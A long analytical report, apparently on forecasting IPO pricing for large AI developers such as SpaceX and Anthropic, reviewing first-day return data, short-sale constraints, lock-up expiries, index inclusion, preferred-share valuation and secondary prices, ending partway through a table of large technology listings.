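A forecast made after the offer is priced but before trading starts can begin with the average first-day return of companies that priced above their range. That average is about 42% when Ritter's figures for 2001–2019 and 2020–2025 are combined. That figure is too high for a very large company that priced only slightly above its range, for three reasons.

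Since 2001, companies with sales above $500 million have had an average first-day return about 70% as large as the average for all companies, so the first adjustment, for size, reduces 42% to 29%. Adding a premium for technology would probably double-count, since popular technology companies are already common among those that price above their range.

The first-day jump also depends on how far a company raises its offer price. Hanley's above-range companies priced 21% above the middle of the range on average. Anthropic priced 12% above it, which is a weaker sign of demand. At Hanley's estimate of 3.8 points for every 10%, this lowers the expected first-day jump by about another 3 points, to about 26%. The true correction may be larger, because the gap between above-range and within-range offerings has more than doubled since the 1980s.

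An average of 26% implies a lower median, because a few extreme jumps raise the average. The difference should be smaller than in the full sample, where the median is barely a third of the average. Offerings priced above their range are far less likely to end the first day near the offer price, and very large offerings have had no extreme jumps. Airbnb's $3.5 billion offering was the largest on Ritter's list to double on its first day.

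These steps suggest a median first-day return of about 20%. The spread around it is a matter of judgment, because Ritter does not publish one for this group:

| Outcome | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Closes at or below the offer price | 1 chance in 8 |
| Middle half of outcomes | +8% to +33% |
| Rises by more than 50% | 1 chance in 10 |

For a company that prices above its range, the chance of a first-day loss is somewhat below 17%, the share of such companies in Hanley's sample that failed to rise, because underpricing in this group has grown since then. The whole distribution of first-day returns should move with the market. A median of 30% or more would be reasonable in a year like 2020, but it might be closer to 10% in a year like 2023. For a company that prices within its range, the same data suggest a median below 10% and a much higher chance of a loss.

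SpaceX and Anthropic both closed near the middle of this distribution. This only weakly supports the distribution, because anyone choosing the adjustments today already knows how those two listings turned out.

The data cannot show whether offerings of tens of billions of dollars follow the same pattern as smaller ones. The jump could be smaller because thousands of analysts have already studied the company, so private information should be worth less, and because there are more shares to meet demand. But the banks have to find buyers for more stock than the whole US market absorbs in most years, and they may need to offer a larger discount.

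The three largest New York offerings by companies without an earlier public price, Alibaba, SpaceX and Anthropic, returned 38%, 19% and 17% on their first day. The average is 25%, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of about −4% to 53%. Even that wide interval is valid only if the three are a random draw from all possible giant offerings. Companies can postpone an IPO when demand is weak, so the giant offerings most likely to fall on their first day may never have reached the market.

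## Large-sample studies of the months and years after listing

On the first day of trading, most shareholders are not allowed to sell, and few people can borrow shares to bet against the company. Both restrictions loosen over the following months. If they were holding up the first day's closing price, the price should then fall.

### Why a small float can raise the price

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that when investors disagree about a company and short selling is difficult, the most optimistic of them set the price. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. When that is impossible, someone who thinks a $60 share is worth $30 has no more effect on the price than someone who thinks it is worth $55, because both can only decline to buy.

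Suppose that the investors interested in Northmere could together hold 230 million shares. Their estimates of its value range evenly from $30 to $70, and nobody can sell short. The 57.5 million shares sold in the IPO use up only a quarter of this buying power, and the most optimistic quarter of investors all value the shares at $60 or more. The price is therefore $60, Northmere's first close, although the average estimate is $50. More supply brings in less enthusiastic buyers:

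| Event | Shares that investors must hold | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First close | 57.5 million | $60 |
| Short sellers borrow and sell 23 million shares | 80.5 million | $56 |
| Or: insiders sell 57.5 million after the lock-up | 115 million | $50 |
| Or: insiders sell 86 million after the lock-up | about 144 million | $45 |

A sale of 86 million shares, about a fifth of what insiders own, is enough to bring Northmere's price down to its six-month level of $45, even if no one changes their mind about the company. The price can also fall because opinions converge. If the first quarterly results narrow the estimates to between $40 and $60, the original 57.5 million shares trade at $55.

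Careful buyers should anticipate this, since the prospectus gives the date the lock-up ends. Miller's argument therefore depends on buyers who ignore the coming supply or expect to sell to someone even more optimistic before it arrives. *Short sales Constraints and Aftermarket IPO Pricing* applies the theory to IPOs and predicts that overpricing should be largest where strong disagreement and obstacles to short selling occur together, and should shrink as both fade.

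In Ritter's data, companies that floated 10% of their shares or less rose by an average of 32.4% on the first day, against 7.6% for those that floated more than 40%, according to Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026). Index.vn's *SpaceX IPO review* cites a further finding that, among companies with revenue above $100 million, those that issued less than 10% of their shares had worse three-year returns, measured from the first day's closing price. But a company whose shares are in great demand can raise the money it needs by selling a small stake, so that demand may explain both the small float and the first-day rise.

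Direct evidence on short selling is less favorable to Miller. Amy Edwards and Kathleen Hanley reported in 2010 that short sellers were active on the first day of nearly every IPO they examined, and most active in those whose price had jumped. In an experiment published in 2013, Steven Kaplan, Tobias Moskowitz and Berk Sensoy had a fund manager lend out a random selection of hard-to-borrow shares. The extra supply lowered the fee for borrowing the shares but did not change their prices. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) found that shares on which analysts disagreed more later earned higher returns, the opposite of what Miller predicted. The last two studies cover listed shares in general, where the float is usually much larger than after an IPO, so they are stronger evidence against the theory as a general law than against applying it to a company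 that has floated 5% of its shares.

### 3Com and Palm

It is usually impossible to prove that a share price is too high, because nobody knows the company's true value. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler described an exception in a 2003 paper. On March 2, 2000, the network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld organizers, for $38 a share. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

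Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06. Each 3Com share came with a claim to 1.525 Palm shares, worth $145, and 3Com also had other businesses and about $10 a share in cash. Yet 3Com closed at $81.81. The two prices implied a value of minus $63 a share for the rest of 3Com, or about minus $22 billion in total, although a share cannot be worth less than zero.

Anyone who wanted Palm shares could have got them for much less by buying 3Com and waiting. A trader could also have tried to profit from the gap by buying 3Com and selling Palm short, but there were very few Palm shares to borrow. Two weeks after the listing, the prices of Palm options implied a value for the shares up to 29% below their market price, so options traders knew that Palm was overpriced. The gap took about two months to close, as short sellers gradually found more shares to borrow. Lamont and Thaler studied 18 such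 partial sales of technology subsidiaries and found that in about a third, the parent company was worth less than its stake in the subsidiary.

Palm's listing shows that a small float can keep a share badly mispriced for weeks, even when the listing is very large and closely watched. This one case can't establish how often that happens. Lamont and Thaler could detect the mispricing only because the parent company's shares carried a claim on the subsidiary's, and the cases they studied come from the dot-com boom, an unusually speculative market.

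### What happens when lock-ups end

The end of a lock-up comes closest to a natural test of Miller's argument, because the supply of shares rises on a date set months earlier. Field and Hanka's *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) examined 1,948 lock-ups from 1988 to 1997. The shares returned 1.5% less than expected over the three days around the expiry, and trading volume rose permanently by 40%. The fall was much larger at companies backed by venture capital, whose venture investors sold more aggressively than executives did. Alon Brav and Paul Gompers (2003) found a drop of similar size among 2,794 IPOs, and Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson found a drop of 1% to 3% among 1,053 listings from 1996 to 1998.

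The fall in share prices around lockup expiry has since become smaller. Among US listings of the past two decades, it averages between 0.7% and 1%, and part of it comes in the days before the expiry. Mayer Brown's *IPO Lockups and Stock Price Declines* describes research that found a spike in short selling just before expiry and a substantial decline in venture-backed shares. The short sellers could not tell which of those shares would fall after the expiry.

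A 1.5% drop would take 90 cents off Northmere's $60 share, far less than the $15 in the example. Insiders may sell less than the example assumes, or sell gradually. Investors may also have lowered the price well in advance, in which case a three-day window would miss most of the effect, as evidence from China suggests it can. A reform that began in 2005 made previously untradable shares in Chinese companies tradable. Prices fell by about 14% more than the market over 141 days, and most of the decline came before the restrictions ended. The reform released far more stock than a normal lock-up does, so the 14% figure is better treated as a reason to distrust short windows than as a forecast.

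In a 2003 study of about 400 internet companies, Ofek and Richardson argued that expiring lock-ups helped end the dot-com bubble. The sector's shares gained more than 1,000% in the two years to February 2000 and lost those gains by the end of 2000. Insiders typically held about 80% of a newly listed company under lock-up, and a very large number of these agreements expired around the time prices collapsed. Internet shares were also unusually expensive to borrow. The timing fits Miller's theory, but the study covers only one crash in one industry. Interest rates were also rising and many of the companies were running out of cash, both of which would have hurt their shares anyway.

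The three-day averages are probably a poor guide for a very large AI developer, because they come mostly from small companies whose insiders held at most a few hundred million dollars of stock. A company worth $1 trillion that has floated 6% could release several times its existing float, and if insiders sold even a third of their shares, buyers would need hundreds of billions of dollars. Releasing the shares in stages would spread the same amount of selling over a longer period.

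### Index funds

An index fund has to hold roughly what its index contains, so it buys the shares of newly added companies regardless of price. The index's rules for admitting companies determine when the fund buys. Several index providers rewrote or reviewed their rules in 2026 with the largest listings in mind.

Companies could previously join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, only at scheduled reviews or to replace a departing member. Nasdaq (2026) argued that this kept large new companies out for too long. Since May 1, a company has been eligible for "fast entry" if its full market value would rank among the top 40 members (*Index Methodology*, Nasdaq, 2026). That threshold was about $100 billion at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Ashurst. Nasdaq ranks the company at the end of its seventh trading day. It typically announces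 the addition after the tenth trading day and adds the company after the fifteenth, according to its *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026).

Since 2017, the CRSP indexes, which cover nearly the whole US market, have admitted eligible IPOs on their fifth trading day. According to Morningstar, they used to exclude companies that floated only a small percentage of their shares, but now accept them if the float is large in dollars. MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, has long added very large IPOs early, after ten trading days. The S&P 500 has been the slowest, because S&P required 12 months of public trading and a record of profit. Avantis Investors' *Beyond the Hype* (2026) reported in April that S&P had proposed to drop the waiting period and to waive the profit test for companies among the 100 largest. It also listed MSCI among the providers still reviewing their rules.

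Most of these indexes weight companies by float, which limits how much the funds must buy. Suppose index funds own a fifth of every company's float, and a company worth $1 trillion lists with a float of $50 billion. The funds would have to buy $10 billion of its shares. If the index weighted the company by its full value instead, they would have to buy $200 billion, four times the float.

Even $10 billion is a fifth of the float, and it leaves fewer shares for everyone else. If index funds take a fifth of Northmere's 57.5 million shares, the remaining 46 million go to the most optimistic 20% of other investors, and the price is $62 instead of $60. Index funds also have to buy more when the float grows, so after insiders sell 86 million shares, the funds take a fifth of those too, and the price is $50 instead of $45. Float weighting therefore raises the price modestly at first and by more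 after insiders sell, provided that the index updates its share count promptly.

*Thrust and Drag*, by the index-data seller Intropic, estimates that index-linked investors owned 27% of SpaceX's initial float by the end of July. It also says that investors had taken this demand into account before the first trade. If so, the first closing price already includes much of the benefit, and a forecaster who adds a further rise for index buying counts it twice.

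Studies of the S&P 500 support the same conclusion. Andrei Shleifer found in 1986 that shares rose by almost 3% when S&P announced their addition to the index, and that the gain lasted for at least two weeks. Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel reported a similar rise that year, but found that it had almost disappeared after two weeks. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon later found that the effect averaged 3.4% in the 1980s and more than 7% in the 1990s, then shrank to less than 1% in the 2010s as more traders learned to buy ahead of index funds.

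Some of that decline may not apply to IPOs. Many companies that join the S&P 500 move up from S&P's index of mid-sized companies, so funds tracking that index sell their shares while S&P 500 funds buy them. A newly listed company has no index funds selling its shares in this way, and its float is small. Avantis warns that index funds may therefore pay temporarily inflated prices, though it has an interest in the argument because it sells funds that do not track indexes.

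### Returns over three years

Ritter's 1991 study made poor long-run returns after listing a standard topic in finance. He followed 1,526 companies that listed between 1975 and 1984 and measured their returns from the close of their first day of trading. After three years they had gained 34% on average, while listed companies of similar size in the same industries had gained 62%. In 1995 he and Tim Loughran extended the work to 4,753 IPOs from 1970 to 1990. These returned 5% a year over five years, compared with 12% for companies of the same size that had not issued shares.

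Ritter now covers 9,253 IPOs through 2024, and his sales tables group a slightly older version of the sample by annual revenue in 2024 dollars. In both sets of tables, he measures returns from the closing price on the first day of trading. The comparison companies in the last column are similar to the IPO companies in market value and in the ratio of book value (recorded assets minus liabilities) to market value.

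| Group | Companies | Three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IPOs | 9,253 | 19.1% | −20.5 points | −8.9 points |
| All technology IPOs | 3,334 | 21.8% | −12.7 | −0.4 |
| Revenue below $10 million | 1,743 | −15.7% | −51.7 | −34.1 |
| Revenue of $100–500 million | 2,562 | 40.0% | −1.7 | +6.4 |
| Revenue of $1 billion or more | 835 | 32.2% | −1.8 | +0.1 |
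| Technology, revenue above $100 million, without 1999–2000 | 963 | 53.1% | +13.7 | +24.4 |

Small companies account for most of the poor record. The 835 companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the group closest to a leading AI developer, almost kept up with the market. Profit matters much less once a company has substantial revenue. Above $100 million, unprofitable companies trailed the market by 2.3 points and profitable ones by 3.0. The very encouraging result for technology in the last row excludes the two worst years to have bought, which nobody could have identified with confidence at the time.

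Comparing companies by revenue also helps to show whether the offer price or the first close was the better estimate of value. Over three years, companies with more than $100 million in revenue beat the market by 13.6 percentage points from the offer price but trailed it by 2.8 points from the first close. For these companies, the first-day jump looks like a lasting correction of an offer price that was too low. Smaller companies trailed the market by 16.0 points from the offer price and 33.7 points from the first close, so even their offer prices were too high on average.

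Outcomes vary enormously around these averages. Nearly 60% of IPOs returned nothing or lost money over three years, according to the wealth manager Baird, and a few great successes pull up the mean. In *IPOs That Double At Debut Usually Dive In The Long Run* (University of Florida, 1997), Ritter found that 18 of the 21 companies whose shares had doubled on their first day had done badly since. Yahoo!, also among the 21, gained almost 3,600% in the three years after its first close.

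Very large recent technology IPOs have done worse than the revenue table suggests. *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026) covers six of the largest since 2012, beginning with Facebook. After six months, five were below their first close, and an equal investment in all six trailed an index fund by about 17 percentage points. Six companies are a very small sample, but their record is a reason not to treat the near-zero average for high-revenue companies as a forecast for the first six months.

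### Do IPOs do worse than similar companies?

In 1997, Brav and Gompers challenged the idea that companies underperform because they are newly listed. They compared 934 venture-backed IPOs and 3,407 without venture backing with listed companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio. The venture-backed companies did not underperform, and the weak returns were concentrated among the smallest non-venture-backed companies. Small companies with low book-to-market ratios that had not recently listed did just as badly. On this view, IPOs perform poorly because many of them belong to a type of stock that performs poorly in general.

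Loughran and Ritter replied in 2000 that the design of such tests hides mispricing. If investors overpay for a whole class of fast-growing companies, comparing a new one with its overpriced peers will make it look normal. Many benchmarks also include recent IPOs. And tests that weight each month equally give too little weight to months with many IPOs, when overpricing should be worst because companies rush to sell expensive shares.

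In 2003, Paul Schultz offered a different objection to the original finding. Companies tend to list after prices have risen. If ten list before a crash and two list after it, the ten that listed before it dominate the average, even if nobody could have predicted the crash. Average returns can therefore be poor even when every first-day closing price was a fair estimate of the company's value.

Ritter now compares newly listed companies with companies that have not issued shares for five years, which keeps recent IPOs out of the benchmark. The result still depends on the period. Matching reduces the shortfall from 19.9 percentage points to 2.3 for listings from 1980 to 1995, much as Brav and Gompers would expect, but only from 20.4 to 14.3 for listings from 1996 to 2023. Avantis points out that the matching ignores profitability and that newly listed companies are often less profitable than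 their matches. This could explain some of the remaining shortfall.

Lock-ups probably don't explain much of the long-run record either. IPOs tend to beat similar companies for six months and fall behind in the next six, as the lock-up theory predicts, but Avantis shows them trailing in the second and third years as well, long after most insiders became free to sell. In Ritter's tables, the 12 direct listings of 2018 to 2021, most of which had no conventional lock-up, trailed the market by 36 percentage points over three years. These were mostly technology companies hit by the 2022 market decline, so they are weak evidence about direct listings in general, but they do show that newly listed stocks can do badly without a restricted float.

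Newly listed shares have tended to lag the market whether the cause is the IPO or the type of stock, so the dispute matters little for forecasting one company's share price. It matters more for choosing a comparison. If Brav and Gompers are right, the recent performance of other large, expensive AI companies is more informative than the company's recent listing.

### Companies with very high multiples

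Ritter has also sorted the companies with at least $100 million in revenue by their price-to-sales multiple. Only 14 of 4,110 went public at more than 40 times sales, Currency reports. They rose an average of 35.4% on the first day, and 12 of the 14 then trailed the market over three years. The group's average shortfall was 15.4 points. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, which also uses Ritter's data, gives a larger shortfall of 58.5 points for companies above 40 times sales, after a first-day rise of 93.6%.

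The difference in first-day returns shows that these are not the same companies. Carson Group's figures probably use the multiple at the first close, which adds companies that passed 40 times sales only because their shares had just jumped. The returns may also start from different prices. Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) says that the 15.4 points run from the first close and that companies below 40 times sales beat the market. They cannot both be right, because companies with this much revenue trailed the market by about 3 points overall from the first close, and the 14 companies above 40 times sales are far too few to cause that. The 15.4 points make more sense as a return from the offer price. If so, someone buying at the first close should expect a result nearer to Carson Group's.

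The larger figure is also hard to rely on, because most of the companies in Carson Group's top category probably listed during the dot-com bubble and fell in the same crash, which makes them closer to one observation than to many. The median technology IPO closed its first day at more than 40 times sales in 1999 and 2000, and the median did not exceed 22 in any other year since 1980.

SpaceX was valued at roughly 96 times sales, far above almost anything in these samples. Anthropic's last private valuation was about 20 times its run-rate revenue. Ritter told Schwab that long-run returns are already weaker for companies valued above 10 times sales. The median technology IPO of 2025 closed its first day at 13.7 times sales.

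## Studies comparing private valuations with public prices

The last private valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share, so its usefulness to a forecaster depends partly on how much the newest shares' extra rights are worth.

### Why the newest shares are worth more

Investors in a funding round normally buy convertible preferred shares. If another company later buys the business, the investors can either take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything (their liquidation preference) or convert to ordinary ("common") shares and take a proportional part of the price.

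Northmere's latest investors paid $2 billion for 50 million of its 500 million shares, or $40 each. Suppose that they rank ahead of all other shareholders, and that a buyer will pay either $30 billion or $1 billion for the company, with equal probability.

| Outcome | Whole company | Each new preferred share | Each other share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sale | $30 billion | $60 | $60 |
| Bad sale | $1 billion | $20 | $0 |
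| Average | $15.5 billion | $40 | $30 |

In the bad sale, the latest investors take the whole $1 billion. That protection makes $40 a fair price for their shares, and nobody has overpaid. The other shares are worth only $30, so Northmere is worth $15.5 billion and the headline valuation of $20 billion is 29% too high.

Some investors also negotiate an IPO ratchet, which gives them extra shares if the offer price is below an agreed level. Suppose Northmere has guaranteed its latest investors $40 a share and goes public at $25. Their $2 billion then entitles them to 80 million shares instead of 50 million. This brings Northmere to 530 million shares, worth $13.25 billion, before it sells any new ones. Without the ratchet, there would be 500 million shares, each worth $26.50 at the same total value. The other shareholders therefore lose $1.50 on each of their 450 million shares, or $675 million,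 to the latest investors. Investors will pay more for shares with such a guarantee, and the higher price raises the headline valuation of the whole company.

### Gornall and Strebulaev's estimates

Legal scholars, including Bartlett (2015) in *A Founder's Guide to Unicorn Creation*, had already noticed the problem. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) measured it for 135 US unicorns in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*. With a team of lawyers and law students, they read the companies' certificates of incorporation, which set out the rights of each class of shares.

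Their method extends the Northmere example from two outcomes to a continuous range. It treats each class of shares as a kind of option on the company's value. Let I be the amount the new investors paid, T the time until the company is sold, listed or closed, X(T) its value then, and f the rule that determines what the new investors receive. If they paid a fair price, then

I = E[e^(−rT) × f(X(T))]

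The right-hand side is their average payoff, calculated with the adjusted probabilities standard in option pricing and discounted at the interest rate r. The certificate supplies f, and a computer searches for the current company value that makes the two sides equal. Gornall and Strebulaev assume that this value fluctuates by 90% a year, that the exit comes after four years on average, and that r is 2.5%.

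For a typical unicorn that raises $100 million at a headline valuation of $1 billion, the method gives a fair value of $771 million. The overstatement depends heavily on the terms:

| Rights of the newest investors | Headline above fair value |
|---|---|
| Money back in a sale, ranking equally with earlier investors | 30% |
| Money back in a sale, ranking ahead of them | 36% |
| Money back guaranteed in an IPO as well | 56% |
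| 1.25 times their money guaranteed in an IPO | 75% |
| Twice their money back in a sale | 94% |

Headline valuations of the 135 unicorns exceeded fair value by an average of 50% and a median of 37%, with a range from 5% to 250%. The version published in 2020 lowers the average to 48%, so fair value was about a third below the headline figure. Almost half of the unicorns had a fair value below $1 billion. Uber, whose latest investors had few special rights, was only 12% overvalued. SpaceX raised money in 2008, after several failed launches, by promising new investors twice their money back in a sale. Its headline valuation rose by 36%, while its estimated fair value fell by 67%.

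The size of these estimates depends on debatable assumptions. Cornerstone Research's *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies* (2022) notes that inputs such as volatility may need adjusting for each company. Volatility matters little, since cutting it from 90% to 50% lowers the median overstatement only from 37% to 34%. Assumptions about the exit matter more. The median falls to 27% if preferred shareholders cannot block an IPO that would hurt them, and to 23% if the company always chooses whichever of an IPO or a sale is better for its common shareholders.

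The method also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) disputes this for AI developers, because a lead investor may also sell the company its computing power and get part of its money back as revenue. Such an investor can afford to pay more than the shares are worth, and if it does, the true overstatement is larger than the method estimates. The paper predicts that public investors will reprice these companies on fundamentals at the IPO. But in the two largest tests so far, SpaceX and Anthropic, public investors paid more than investors in the last private round.

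### Why the overstatement need not appear as a fall

In most IPOs, preferred shares convert to common shares and lose their special rights. Many unicorns exempt their newest investors from forced conversion if the IPO goes badly, but the median exemption in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample applied only if the company had lost more than three quarters of its value.

Suppose Northmere's good outcome is an IPO at $60 a share instead of a sale. The preferred shares rise from $40 to $60, and the common shares double from $30 to $60. The company is then worth $30 billion, 50% more than its last private valuation, even though that valuation was 29% too high when investors set it. The liquidation preference was valuable because Northmere might fail, and a successful IPO removes most of that risk. A forecaster who cuts the last private valuation by a third before an IPO is therefore correcting for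 a risk that the listing largely eliminates.

Gornall and Strebulaev's own data support this reading. By August 2017, 44 of their companies had gone public, found a buyer or failed, on average 18 months after their last round. When these companies are sorted into fifths, the average value in each fifth was 1%, 56%, 97%, 119% and 213% of the last headline valuation. The simple average of these figures is 97%, so the headline valuation was close to right on average for companies that exited, even though the model's estimates of fair value were much lower. However, share prices were rising in these years, and most of the sample was still private.

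Generous terms for investors are still a sign that a bad outcome is more likely. The companies with the worst exits had been overvalued by 79% on average, compared with 43% for those with the best exits, probably because investors demand the strongest protection from the companies they trust least. However, generous terms do not justify applying the same percentage discount to every company.

### How mutual funds value private shares

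Some US mutual funds own shares in private companies and must report a value for those shares to the SEC. Several funds often hold identical shares, so researchers can compare their estimates. Agarwal, Barber and colleagues found in *Private company valuations by mutual funds* that funds valued the same shares at considerably different prices, rarely updated them, and revised them sharply when the company raised money again. These jumps and the resulting gains in the funds' own prices were partly predictable.

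A 2022 version of the paper reports that fund groups with larger private holdings or better access to information updated their valuations more often, and that their returns jumped less at new funding rounds. Most fund valuations therefore repeat the price from the last round after a delay and add little information. A change that a large, well-informed holder makes between rounds deserves more attention.

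Funds also tend to ignore the differences between classes of shares. Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2023), in *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?*, found that funds valued their older preferred shares at nearly the price of the newest shares, 43% above the value implied by an option model. The model is similar to Gornall and Strebulaev's and also assumes 90% volatility, so this result does not independently confirm theirs. But funds sometimes reported the same price for two classes with different rights, and the company values implied by the two classes then differed by 37% on average.

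Equal prices would make sense if an IPO were certain, but 45% of the funds' first investments in startups were followed by an IPO within five years, and about 40% of the companies were still private. The funds' valuations were closer to the model's in the year before an IPO.

### Secondary prices in 2026

Secondary sales test an old valuation more directly, provided that the shares trade. Zheng and Wilkins group figures from the trading platform Forge by the year of each company's last funding round. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sold at a median of 59% below that round's price. The median discount was 45% for companies that last raised money in 2023, 20% for 2024, 5% for 2025 and zero for 2026.

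Age alone does not explain this pattern. Private valuations peaked in 2021, and companies that could raise money at a higher price since then have often done so, which moves them into a later group and leaves the weaker companies in the older groups.

Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins (2026), in *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker*, compared secondary prices with the price in the last funding round for 18 of the largest private companies at the end of June. The median secondary price was within 0.1% of the last-round price, but prices ranged from 51% below it (the payments company Ripple) to 442% above it (the brain implant maker Neuralink). The typical gap was 12 percentage points for companies whose last round was less than six months old and 30 for the others. A recent round is a reasonable central estimate with a substantial margin of error.

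Anthropic's secondary price was 32% above its spring round, and OpenAI's was 1% above its own. Anthropic's offer price in November valued its existing shares at nearly 50% more than in the spring, so the secondary price had correctly indicated a rise but understated it. Granda and colleagues found the same at SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras, which both listed about 30% above their final private marks.

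Secondary prices can also be out of date. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion. Cursor's secondary valuation was $36.3 billion on the day of the agreement and fell to $32.8 billion by the end of the month. No trades had been recorded since April. Forecasters should check when the shares last traded before relying on a secondary price.

### Three listings below an earlier private valuation

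The payments company Square, the grocery delivery company Instacart and the Swedish lender Klarna all went public at much lower valuations than private investors had once given them.

| Company | Earlier private valuation | Offer price | Opening price | First close | First close compared with that valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, November 2015 | $6 billion ($15.46 a share) | $9 | $11.20 | $13.07 | −15% |
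| Instacart, September 2023 | $39 billion ($125 a share) | $30 | $42 | $33.70 | −73% |
| Klarna, September 2025 | $45.6 billion | $40 | $52 | $45.82 | about −62% |

Investors in Square's last round, Series E, paid $15.46 a share and received a ratchet, which guaranteed them at least $18.56 worth of shares in an IPO for each share they had bought. When Square cut its offer price to $9, below the $11 to $13 range that Primack (2015) reports in *Term Sheet*, it owed them $93 million in extra shares. Some of them had invested only a month earlier, according to Fortune (2015). The ratchet made $15.46 safe to pay even for an investor who expected a much lower offer price, so the price in a recent round is informative about a company's value only if the round's terms are ordinary.

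Gornall and Strebulaev present Square as support for their model, which gave a fair value of $2.2 billion at the time of the Series E round in 2014. Share prices support the model less well. It valued a common share at about a third of the Series E price, or roughly $5. Public investors paid $9 a share in the offering the following year, and the stock closed its first day at $13.07, closer to the Series E price than to the model's value. Whole-company values are hard to compare because sources count Square's shares differently. At the offer price, its fully diluted value was about $3.2 billion according to the venture capital firm a16z (2015), and $4.28 billion according to Primack.

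Instacart's IPO price was far below its private valuation mainly because that valuation was old. The $39 billion figure dated from early 2021, when the pandemic had greatly increased demand for grocery delivery and technology shares were near their peak. By March 2022, the company had cut its internal estimate to about $24 billion. EquityZen's *The State of the Unicorn* puts the IPO price 74% below the private round, but most of that decline had happened before the IPO.

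Whether Klarna listed above or below its private valuation depends on which valuation is used. It was valued at $45.6 billion at its peak in 2021 and at $6.7 billion when it raised money again in 2022. At the close of its first day of trading it was worth about $17 billion, which is 62% below the peak but more than two and a half times the last private valuation. Counts of companies that listed "below their private valuation" can mix these two comparisons, and a forecaster needs the one with the last round.

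### Direct listings

A direct listing has no offer price. The exchange publishes a reference price, often based on recent private trades, but nobody has to trade at it, and the opening auction sets the first public price. Many of the private trades in companies that listed this way were in common shares, so preferred rights distort the comparison between private and public prices less than they do when the private price comes from a funding round.

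| Company | Reference price | Opening price | First close | First close compared with reference price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, April 2018 | $132 | $165.90 | $149.01 | +13% |
| Slack, June 2019 | $26 | $38.50 | $38.62 | +49% |
| Palantir, September 2020 | $7.25 | $10 | $9.50 | +31% |
| Coinbase, April 2021 | $250 | $381 | $328.28 | +31% |

All four closed well above their reference price. BNN Bloomberg's *Very Silly Reference Prices Prove to Be Surprisingly Accurate* found an average gain of 34% for the first six major direct listings in New York, almost the same as the 36% first-day return on IPOs over the same period. The reference price can differ from what private buyers had paid, so this gain does not prove that they had undervalued the companies by a third. Palantir's bankers told investors to expect an opening price of about $10, according to SiliconANGLE (2020), and the shares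 opened at that price.

First-day closing prices were above the prices of actual private trades in some listings and below them in others. Slack's reference price matched its private trades, according to Forge Global's *A Tale of Direct Listings*, so its first close was 49% above both. Shares in the software company Asana traded privately at an average of $25.11 in the month before its 2020 listing and closed their first day at $28.80, up 15%. Coinbase's private trades averaged about $344 in early 2021, and its first close was about 5% below that average, though far above its reference price. Individual trades also varied widely in price, with Asana's ranging from $14.24 to $28 within one month.

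Part of any increase from the private valuation to the public price is probably payment for liquidity. Private buyers want a discount on shares that they may be unable to resell for years, and a listing removes that risk. Supply was also less restricted at Spotify than in a normal IPO. Almost all existing shareholders could sell on the first day, according to Latham & Watkins' *Spotify Case Study* (2018), so it is harder to attribute the higher price to a small float. Palantir is a weaker test because it kept most of its insiders' shares locked up.

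All of these companies were well known and listed in a generally strong market. Later direct listings offer little further evidence, because most have been of very small companies, as the University of Florida's *Direct Listings* shows.

### Companies that stay private

Comparisons of private and public prices leave out companies that never list. Suppose 100 companies each have a last private valuation of $10 billion, and public investors would value them at anything from $4 billion to $14 billion, evenly spread. The public values average $9 billion, so the private valuations are too high on average. If every company that would be worth less than $8 billion stays private, those that list are worth $11 billion on average. A study of listings would then find that public prices were 10% higher than private valuations.

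Most companies whose private valuations public investors would reject never file for an IPO. The office rental company WeWork did file, but it withdrew its offering in 2019 after investors rejected its valuation. Bloomberg Law's *Unicorns Fade as Shrinking Valuations Limit IPO Prospects* (2023) reports that of 128 companies that had been valued at $1 billion or more as of 2021, nearly 90% were worth less in private trades by late 2023. Carta's *Many 2021 Unicorns Were Wildly Overvalued* followed 616 US unicorns from the end of 2021. Only 78 had since gone public or found a buyer, and 67 of those still private had raised money at a lower valuation. Most of the others had not raised money since, so their old valuations had not been tested.

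Some companies list at a lower price anyway, because they need cash or because their staff and early investors are tired of waiting. Fourteen unicorns did so in 2025, and BioCentury's *IPO step-ups becoming rare* (2025) found that 11 of 24 US biotechnology IPOs since the start of 2024 came at or below the last private valuation. Biotechnology companies spend heavily for years before they earn much, and often cannot postpone raising money. Leading AI developers also need very large amounts of cash. If private investors stopped providing it, these developers might have to list in a weak market that a more profitable company could wait out.

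Forecasters can use the record of companies that listed to estimate an AI developer's first close, assuming it lists. To estimate its value on a fixed date, they also have to correct for survivorship by allowing for a delayed or cancelled listing. For example, a company might have a 70% chance of listing by that date. If listing would make it worth 10% more than in its last round, but having to stay private would make it worth 30% less, the expected change is a fall of 2%.

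## Case histories of large technology listings, 2004 to 2025

The eleven listings below allow comparison of each company's successive prices, for example to see whether a large first-day jump later reversed. Averages over thousands of IPOs do not show this. The eleven include most of the large technology offerings that analysts cite as precedents for AI developers.

### Eleven listings

| Company | Last private valuation | Value at offer | Price-to-sales multiple | Offer price | Opening price | First close | After 6 months | After 12 months |
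|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Aug. 2004 | about $0.1 billion (1999) | $23 billion | 10 | $85 | $100 | $100.34 | $198 | $280 |
| Facebook, May 2012 | $50 billion (2011) | $104 billion | 26 | $38 | $42.05 | $38.23 | $24 | $26 |
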